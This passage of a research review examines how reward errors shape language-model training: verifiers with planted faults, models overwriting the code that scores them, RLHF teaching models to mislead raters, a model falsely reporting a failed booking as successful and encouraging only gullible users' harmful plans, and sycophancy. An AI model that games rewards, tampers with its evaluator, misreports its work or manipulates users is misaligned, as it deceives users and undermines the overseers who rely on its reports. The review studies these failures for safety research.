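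Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Two different truths imply exactly the same data, so no amount of data can tell them apart. In the yes-or-no example too, the same observed rates fit two opposite rankings. Observed rates of 0.52 and 0.38 fit true rates of 0.6 and 0.4 if f = 0.1 and m = 0.2. They fit true rates of 0.4 and 0.6 equally well if f = 0.8 and m = 0.9, which makes J −0.7.

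Assuming that J is positive, as Guerdan and colleagues do for medical records, rules out this second explanation. The assumption is enough to recover the ranking if all actions share the same error rates, but not if the rates can differ. For example, an observed rate of 0.91 could come from an action that succeeds 91% of the time under a perfect checker, or from the tampering action that succeeds 10% of the time, and J is positive in both cases.

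Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, since the observed rewards need not be related to the true rewards when every corruption function is allowed. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how a typical agent will perform. It is useful in practice because it shows that any guarantee requires an assumption about the reward channel, which the designers must justify using something other than the observed rewards.

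### Knowing that corruption is possible

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward rather than as the goal. This Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates these probabilities as data arrive, and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. They compare it with an ordinary agent that maximises expected observed reward.

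They also make the problem much easier. The designers guarantee that some states are safe from corruption, and only a limited number of the other, risky states can be corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there. High true rewards are also common among the risky states. For example, at least half of them have a true reward of at least 0.5, and the same holds in proportion for other reward levels.

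Both agents can still fail almost completely. If corruption can affect at least two risky states, then in some classes of environments each agent's worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

Take ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The ordinary agent explores them all and settles in the state that reads 1. But the same readings could come from an environment in which that state is really worth 0.1, the state that reads 0.1 is really worth 1, and the other eight readings are correct. There the agent earns 0.1 per step when it could earn 1, a regret of 0.9. The Bayesian agent may settle on a different state, because its initial beliefs determine which reading it trusts most. Whatever its favourite is, a similar swap makes that state nearly worthless without changing any reading. (The proof requires that the agent's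 beliefs single out one favourite, which almost all initial beliefs do.)

This is again a worst-case result. The Bayesian agent does as well as possible on average according to its own beliefs, and it could do well in practice if those beliefs matched the way corruption really arises. But the readings cannot correct a mistaken belief about which states are corrupt. Safe states don't help, because an agent in a safe state learns only what that state is worth. The agent therefore never gets evidence that a corrupt state's reward is inflated. This led Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues to propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while in another.

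### Errors that help or do no harm

Even when a mismeasured reward ranks actions correctly, a learning algorithm may take a very long time to reach the action that scores highest. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises under policy-gradient training. They analyse a simplified model with a single prompt, a fixed set of possible outputs and exact gradients.

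The classification depends on how strongly training pushes each output, which in the simplest version of the model is the output's probability multiplied by its advantage. A fairly good output that the model often produces can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one it rarely produces. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a fairly good one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and everything else has a reward of −1. The fairly good output initially gets a push about 89 times as strong as the best one. The policy can then concentrate on it so heavily that progress almost stops.

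| Effect | Error |
|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad output gets a higher reward than the best one, so training can end in reward hacking |
| Harmful | A bad output gets a middling reward and starts out more likely than the best one, so training may stall on it |
| Benign | An output gets a wrong reward that is below the policy's initial average, so it usually attracts no probability (unless it is in fact the best output) |
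| Benign | An output that the initial policy almost never produces gets a wrong reward |
| Beneficial | A mediocre output that starts out more likely than the best one gets a low reward, so training avoids stalling on it |

The beneficial error changes the ranking because it gives a mediocre output the same reward as the worst one. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can still save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best output is rare enough at the start. The second harmful error can slow training even when it leaves the best output ranked first. Testing whether the observed reward ranks outputs correctly therefore only partly predicts how well it will work in training.

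They used the classification to adjust the usual accuracy score for reward models, which counts how often a model scores the better output higher. Their version ignores a mistake if the worse outputs all score below the policy's current average. It was generally better than plain accuracy at predicting which of 13 reward models would improve a language model most, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The classification is also relevant to partial credit. When one of two instructions was much easier to follow, rewarding each separately could teach a model to follow only the easier one.

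In these terms, the tampering action with an observed rate of 0.91 is a harmful error of the first kind, but its effect may be slow to appear. If the agent almost never tampers at first, training can stall on the careful solution at 0.52, as it would on any mediocre output, and this would delay the agent's discovery of tampering.

The guarantee that errors on rare outputs do little harm covers only a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer those outputs must be at the start. In the bound that Shang and colleagues prove, the permitted starting probability falls exponentially with training time. The bound is conservative, so tampering that starts out more frequent than it permits isn't necessarily dangerous, but a low initial rate of tampering is weak reassurance about a long training run.

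## Which reward errors do language models learn to exploit?

Tampering with the score can earn a model more reward than honest work, but the model learns to tamper only if it tries this during training and the training reinforces it. Researchers have studied when this happens by training language models against verifiers with known faults. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given the true reward, it is independent of the question and the model's output, which makes it nondifferential. It calls an error systematic if it depends on the question or the output, for example on whether the output contains a keyword. An error that depends on the output is differential, and a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, adds that a false positive is exploitable only if the model produces its trigger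 often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Random errors mostly slow training

*Rate or Fate?* tests its prediction that training helps if Youden's J is positive and does harm if J is negative. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They scored each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems on the first attempt.

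| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results fit the prediction, although the runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training. At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper's equations suggest that this is because false positives led to smaller updates when the model solved only 12.8% of problems. At that solve rate, a verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs gives few rewards, so GRPO divides each advantage by a small standard deviation, and the updates are about 2.3 times as large as with a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong programs. Once most programs are correct, the verifier that accepts wrong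 programs produces the larger updates.

Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. With this penalty, the equations predict that noise slows learning and also lowers the final success rate. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which El Mansouri and colleagues used this penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model, though other features of the set-up may explain part of the loss.

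Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and, for some of them, flipped the reward of every answer. With 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), the model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. With 50% flipped (J = 0), training failed. But *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped (J = 0.4). Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance of noise to weaker reasoning ability before training.

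The Qwen result may also be partly due to memorization. The survey reports that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. A high MATH-500 score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from its noisy rewards.

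GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so it matters whether an error affects one answer or the whole group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and randomly flipped the verifier's results, drawing new flips each time a problem came up. The best validation score was 0.900 with a clean verifier, 0.891 when all the results in a group had a 10% chance of being flipped together, and 0.864 when each answer's results had a separate 10% chance of being flipped.

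Flips that hit a whole group are dependent errors, because a single event causes all of them, and here that dependence reduces the harm. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one and keeps the correct sign when p is below 0.5. Separate flips can scramble the order within a group. Lv and colleagues had expected flips of single answers to have little effect on final performance, but these results suggest otherwise. The evidence is thin, because the separate-flip setting had only two runs and the validation set had only 90 problems. Even for group flips at 20%, where the average loss was under one point, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

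### Errors that a model can trigger

Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", regardless of its answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% and then fell. The model had begun to revisit its reasoning so many times that it reached its output limit before giving an answer.

Egashira and colleagues planted simpler faults in an otherwise exact verifier. In one setting, the verifier accepted any output that contained the word "python". They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table gives each model's first-attempt accuracy on new problems.

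| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

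With "Certainly", the models mostly kept their ordinary reasoning and put the word in front. Once nearly every output passed, all the answers in a group got the same reward, so there was no advantage left to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, and training reinforced this habit until they could barely do the sums. OLMo3-32B also plateaued with "Certainly" and collapsed with "python".

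False negatives did much less damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both models then learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

Ordinary maths checkers make this type of error. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a correct answer in an equivalent form, so any rejection is a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* reports that four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. The survey also shows that such errors can make training less effective. In one comparison, a model trained with a rule-based checker scored 51.82, against 54.46 when the researchers repaired the checker's false negatives.

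### Why some triggers spread and others disappear

Models learn to exploit a trigger only if it works often enough. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen at first headed towards collapse, but its accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps.

*Checking the Checkers* explains the first result by a low conditional advantage, a quantity that Egashira and colleagues define. That cannot be right, because conditional advantage depends on the true reward and not on how often the trigger works. A likelier explanation is that answering correctly came to earn more reward than using the trigger. A wrong answer containing "python" earned 0.5 on average, whereas a model that learns arithmetic can earn about 0.86. The untrained model was right only about 20% of the time, so the trigger earned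 more at the start, but it was presumably too rare to become dominant before the model learned to earn more by answering correctly.

Conditional advantage measures whether the outputs that contain a trigger are better or worse than usual. For a trigger t, it is

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t

where A*(y) is the advantage that output y would have under the true reward. Suppose 20% of all answers are correct, but only 10% of those with the trigger are. The standard deviation of the true rewards is 0.4, so C is (0.1 − 0.2)/0.4, or −0.25.

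Egashira and colleagues chose 51 three-word phrases that OLMo3-7B already used in 5% to 15% of its outputs, and trained a separate model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
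| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because they spread together with correct answers. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how common they were. "Let me verify" died out as the model learned to solve the problems, but "Reason step by" was common enough to spread before that, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

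According to the survey, the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues do not multiply the two, and these cases show why the product would mislead. In the order of the table, the products are about 0.011, 0.033, −0.008 and −0.017. The product for "Let me verify" falls between those for a phrase that caused a plateau and one that caused a collapse, yet "Let me verify" did the least harm of the four.

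Initial frequency also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during the experiment, so this verifier fault did not affect it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about wrong labels in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, where a label's influence on training depends on what the current policy can generate. This may be why wrong answer keys can hurt more than random flips. In a study by Zhu and Kang, described in *Checking the Checkers*, the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes. They lowered performance by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

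### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Planted triggers are artificial, and real verifiers may have faults that are harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. The experiment used 250 short Python tasks whose original test suites have about three tests each and accept some wrong programs. One group of models trained on the original tests, while the other trained on about 105 extra tests per task instead. Both groups used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five random seeds and 400 training steps.

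Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. Zhang scored both groups on 292 new tasks using extra tests, and the models trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse. The 90% interval ran from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

The extra tests are also imperfect. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Treating every failure as an error in the original tests would have roughly doubled the number of errors attributed to them.

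Even so, the original suites rewarded many wrong programs, and they accepted the same wrong program every time it appeared. Unlike random flips, these errors do not average out. Several findings help to explain why they did so little harm:

- **Equal pay:** A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. If a group contains both, training does not favour the wrong one. Among groups in which at least one program passed, only 11.9% contained no correct program among those that passed, as judged by the extra tests.
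- **No common trick:** The errors belonged to particular tasks. On the task that produced the most lasting errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search found no sign of deliberate cheating. A word like "python", by contrast, earned a reward on every question.
- **Existing mistakes:** Untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs. The weak tests let these mistakes through, but training did not have to invent them.

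If the models had been learning to exploit the tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests should have grown. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, and the share did not rise in either. It also did not rise in new 800-step runs with those two models, though for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, the analysis would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

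An error can therefore be differential without being easy to exploit. A wrong program's reward still depends on which mistake it contains, but finding a mistake that earns reward on each task is little easier than solving the task. That may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the programs were short, and the longer runs reused the same 250 tasks. The average could also hide some damage, though no clear pattern emerged on new tasks whose original tests were weak. After training on the original tests, the first model did 1.60 points worse on these tasks and the second did 1.39 points better.

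Language models used as judges can have naturally occurring flaws that a model can exploit on any question. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which 94.26% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted them as an answer. In another study, training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs on maths problems, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. The policies settled on this within about 170 steps.

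Plesner and colleagues saw a less complete failure when they replaced their unit tests with a model that predicted the test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, validation performance peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps, then declined to 0.652 while the judge's scores rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.871. They did only one run with each judge and did not identify what the model trained with the smaller judge had exploited, if anything.

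### Models that can change their own evaluator

The faults described so far are reward gaming, because the models left the verifier unchanged. *Checking the Checkers* also covers two studies of tampering, in which a model could overwrite the code that scored it.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models in such an environment. Two learned to tamper, and their true performance stopped improving. The researchers then trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained tampering, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of them, both from the Qwen family, began to tamper within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. At the peak, 80% to 90% of their outputs involved tampering. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, tampered little or not at all.

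Wu and Tang found that tampering can return after it seems to have stopped. The model's early attempts failed, so it went back to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded and spread. This happened most readily when honest rewards were scarce. A failed attempt earns no reward, so training makes further attempts less likely. But if honest solutions also rarely succeed, a single successful attempt can have a large advantage over the other outputs in its group. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its outputs and solving 1.2% of the programming problems. A drop in tampering early in training is poor evidence that the model has stopped for good.

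Evidence about the most capable models comes mainly from tests run after training. The survey reports exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% for 13 frontier models on tasks that use software tools. Better protection of the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. Such tests, like METR's test of o3, show what a finished model does when it has the opportunity, but not which error in its training rewards led to that behavior.

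DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, chose rule-based rewards for its R1 model because they are harder to hack. But models can still exploit rules that check only part of what matters. One logic benchmark checked predicted labels but not the rule behind them, and one model listed labels instead of working out the rule on up to 74% of hard tasks. Zhang also cites a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned more broadly.

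Controlled training experiments on such systems are lacking. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. None of the 46 used a verifier to score an agent's work on long tasks.

### What the error rate misses

A verifier's error rate before training covers only the outputs the model produces at that point. One verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the phrase "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of OLMo3-7B's initial outputs. About 84% of the model's initial answers were wrong, so the verifier's initial false-positive rate was at most about 15%, and its J (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) was at least 0.85. A verifier that randomly accepts half of all wrong answers has a J of only 0.5. Yet the model trained with the phrase finished at 2% accuracy, while the one trained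 with random acceptance finished at 87.4%.

Reducing the number of reward errors can make training worse. Egashira and colleagues first had the verifier accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct value, on either side. They then had it accept such answers on only one side, which halved the range of accepted errors and lowered the initial false-positive rate. The models, especially OLMo3-7B, did worse, probably because the one-sided reward pushed them to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

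To predict such outcomes, a developer needs to know whether one trick works across many questions, whether the model already uses it, how reliably it earns reward compared with honest work, and whether it interferes with solving the task. Developers can measure some of this before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how often a program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This rate predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80), but not how much harm those rewards would do. Conditional advantage is a better indicator of harm, but calculating it requires the true reward for a sample of outputs, and it covers only triggers that someone has thought to look for.

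## How do errors enter when people supply the feedback?

No simple program can check whether medical advice is sensible or a summary is fair, so developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Errors can enter when an answer sways the person judging it, or when the reward model gives higher scores for a feature, such as length, that merely accompanied the answers people liked.

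### Answers that sway the rater

Let H stand for the rater's state: what they believe, how they feel and which evidence they have seen. The graph then has two paths from an answer A to its rating R:

A → R* → R

A → H → R

H is one component of the error node U_R, so the second path makes the error differential. Medicine has two versions of this problem. In observer bias, something other than the outcome sways the person assessing it, as happened with the neurologists who knew which patients had received plasma exchange. In reporting bias, people misreport their own or their family's outcomes, as some parents did in the asthma example. A paid rater resembles the neurologists, while a user who clicks thumbs-up after a chat is closer to the parents. An answer games the channel if it appeals to a weakness the rater already has, and tampers with the channel if it changes the rater's beliefs.

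Early evidence came from work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) then measured how RLHF changes raters' error rates. Raters judged answers from versions of a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each one. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story and ten minutes for a program.

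Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. To compare false-positive rates fairly, the researchers used only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
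| Programming, two simplest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. In training, programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which the researchers chose because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Faulty programs that passed these tests therefore tended to fool people too. Because the errors are dependent, a developer who uses human evaluators to audit a reward modelled on human evaluators has two records with a shared source of error.

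Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind these experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts. In the story task, the reward models never received the story, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The language model received such a short extract that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Training could therefore teach it to write plausible arguments, but could hardly teach it to answer correctly. In the programming task, the set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments). This limit may itself have encouraged dense code.

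In the ICLR Blogposts reanalysis, supplying the full stories, switching to a newer model and making some smaller changes raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and eliminated the reward hacking. The reanalysis attributes the original result to the missing text. But when the text was cut again and the newer model kept, accuracy stayed near chance and the hacking did not return, so another of the changes must have mattered as well. The reanalysis covers one of the three set-ups and does not repeat the human study. The ratings that Wen and colleagues collected still show that a model's answers can change people's error rates, but they are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF changes those rates.

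### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train directly on users' reactions, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and simulated users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down came from other language models. In one setting, the model's attempt to book a trip failed, but the user could not see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users asked for support with harmful plans such as drug use. They rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to give it.

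The behaviour persisted when only 2% of the users in the second setting were gullible and the rest rewarded honest advice. Encouraging every user would have lowered the average reward, because 98% would have been displeased. The model learned to recognise the gullible users from background details in the conversation and encouraged only them, which raised the average. An audit that averaged over all users would have found a change in only about one conversation in fifty. The researchers wrote the background details to imply that a person was gullible or independent, so the clues may have been plainer than in real conversations.

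Two countermeasures had limited success. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company released over 24 and 25 April to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

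The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no separate results for each change, so the contribution of the thumbs data is unknown.

Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Its user trials typically count thumbs-up and thumbs-down among their measures, so the trial probably shared a source of error with the new reward signal. The testers' impressions were a separate measurement with different errors, and OpenAI later concluded that it should have paid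 more attention to them.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a modest lean in the ratings becomes a large change in behaviour. In their idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer y to prompt x by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

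π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here r is the learned reward and β is the strength of training. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, so the trained model agrees 40% of the time if β is 1 and 65% if β is 2. A model that never agreed before training would still never agree afterward.

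When rewards vary within each group, the strength of training can also determine whether agreement becomes more or less common. Suppose ten equally common agreeing answers make up 20% of a model's responses, and a single correction makes up the rest. Raters prefer nine of the ten to the correction in 60% of comparisons, but they prefer the tenth, which is grossly wrong, in only 1%. The usual reward model scores answers by log-odds, so the tenth answer brings the average reward for agreement slightly below that of the correction. Very weak training therefore makes agreement a little rarer. But at a β of 1, the tenth answer nearly vanishes, the other nine become more common, and agreement rises to about 25%.

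To see how common such biases are, the researchers collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the others.

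Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared beliefs matter, people who rate answers to their own questions should be more biased than independent raters. Thumbs-up data, whose errors resemble reporting bias, would then be more biased towards agreement than paid raters' judgements.

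They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. In the first example above, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20%. But applying the correction requires knowing which beliefs are false, and the ratings don't contain that information.

Sycophancy also affects models built for reasoning. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* gave models contradictory maths problems, and GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36% of them. Further training on preferences made this behaviour more common.

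### When the user's preferences change

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users later regret trusting a flattering model. But a longer horizon also gives a model more time to change what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under weak conditions, a system that maximises users' momentary ratings over a long enough period always has an incentive to influence those users. Shortening the period can create other incentives to influence them.

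In one example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. Over ten steps, the ratings he gives add up to 800, although the same steps are worth −1,000 by his original preferences.

As with the recommender system that changes its users' preferences, whether this difference is measurement error depends on how the designers define R*. Let θ stand for Bob's preferences:

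A → θ → R

If R* refers to his original preferences, this is an error path like the one through H. If R* follows his preferences as they change, the graph also has an arrow from θ to R*. The ratings are identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to determine which definition is right.

Always using the original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system faithful to those preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what such a system should aim for. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a different story in which the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone may not determine whether the influence is acceptable.

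In many cases, though, both definitions of R* give the same result. A user who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that never happened would presumably withdraw it on learning the truth. The model changed what the user believed but not what they wanted, so the rating is wrong under either definition. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but the assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is happy with her fast food. Alice might know exactly what the assistant did and still be satisfied. Her later ratings are errors only if the designers have decided that her earlier wishes take priority. Asking whether a person would stand by a rating after learning what the system did therefore separates deception from a real change of preference, but it does not settle which preference should count.

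### Reward models that credit length or style

Even if nobody sways the raters, a reward model can draw the wrong lesson from their ratings. Several recent papers call this confounding and try to adjust for it. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, study reward models that score each step of a maths solution, so that a search can keep the most promising attempts. In their graph, X is the reasoning, Y the score and Z a feature unrelated to correctness, such as length or a stock phrase:

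X → Y

X ← Z → Y

The second line is a fork, so Z creates an association between reasoning and score that has nothing to do with logic. The standard remedy is backdoor adjustment:

E[Y | do(X)] = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The method scores the same reasoning at every level of the feature, then averages the scores according to how common each level is. To do this inside a neural network, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features that were unusually active on incorrect steps that scored highly, then varied those features and averaged the resulting scores. Across three language models and two reward models, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Varying randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores.

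CausalRM, the method that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, starts from a different graph:

answer → causal features → reward

answer → non-causal features → reward

CausalRM aims to remove the last arrow in the causal graph. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first part alone. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to make those estimates less accurate. Models trained with CausalRM gave correct final answers to 74.0% of maths problems, compared with 67.8% for a standard reward model and 72.5% for the best rival method.

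The two graphs place style differently. Song and colleagues treat it as a common cause of the reasoning and the score, but the length of an argument is a property of the argument and doesn't come before it. CausalRM places such features between the answer and the reward. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* does too, and calls them a spurious mediator.

Song and colleagues' reason for the arrow from Z to Y matters more than Z's position in the graph. They write that annotators tend to give higher scores to certain styles regardless of the logic. If so, the ratings are wrong in a way that depends on the answer, which is differential measurement error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, similarly call the effect of a rater's stress on their ratings a "structured confound". Stress does not influence what the model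 wrote, so in epidemiological terms it too is a source of measurement error.

### Why the diagnosis matters

There are two different explanations for why raters might approve long answers more often:

- **Length is a correlate:** length ← care → R* → rating. Careful writers produce answers that are both longer and better, and raters judge quality correctly.
- **Length sways raters:** length → rating ← R*. Raters give bad answers the benefit of the doubt if they are long.

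Suppose people rate 100 long answers and 100 short ones. Both explanations can produce exactly the same ratings:

| | Length is a correlate | Length sways raters |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers approved | 80 | 80 |
| Short answers approved | 20 | 20 |
| Long answers that are good | 80 | 20 |
| Short answers that are good | 20 | 20 |
| Bad answers among the approved long ones | 0 | 60 |

In the first case, a reward model that scores longer answers higher would reward an agent for padding, but the existing ratings are enough to correct it. Among answers of equal length, raters approved the good ones and rejected the bad ones. A reward model that learns from these comparisons has to rely on differences in quality, so it doesn't reward padding. Asking the same raters to judge some padded answers would also help.

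In the second case, adjusting for length removes the bonus for length but doesn't correct the wrong approvals. Three quarters of the approved long answers are bad, so the reward model also learns to reward whatever made those answers convincing. More ratings from the same people would repeat the error. The developers need trusted labels, for instance from experts with unlimited time. If experts checked 20 of the approved long answers, they would find no bad ones in the first case and about 15 in the second.

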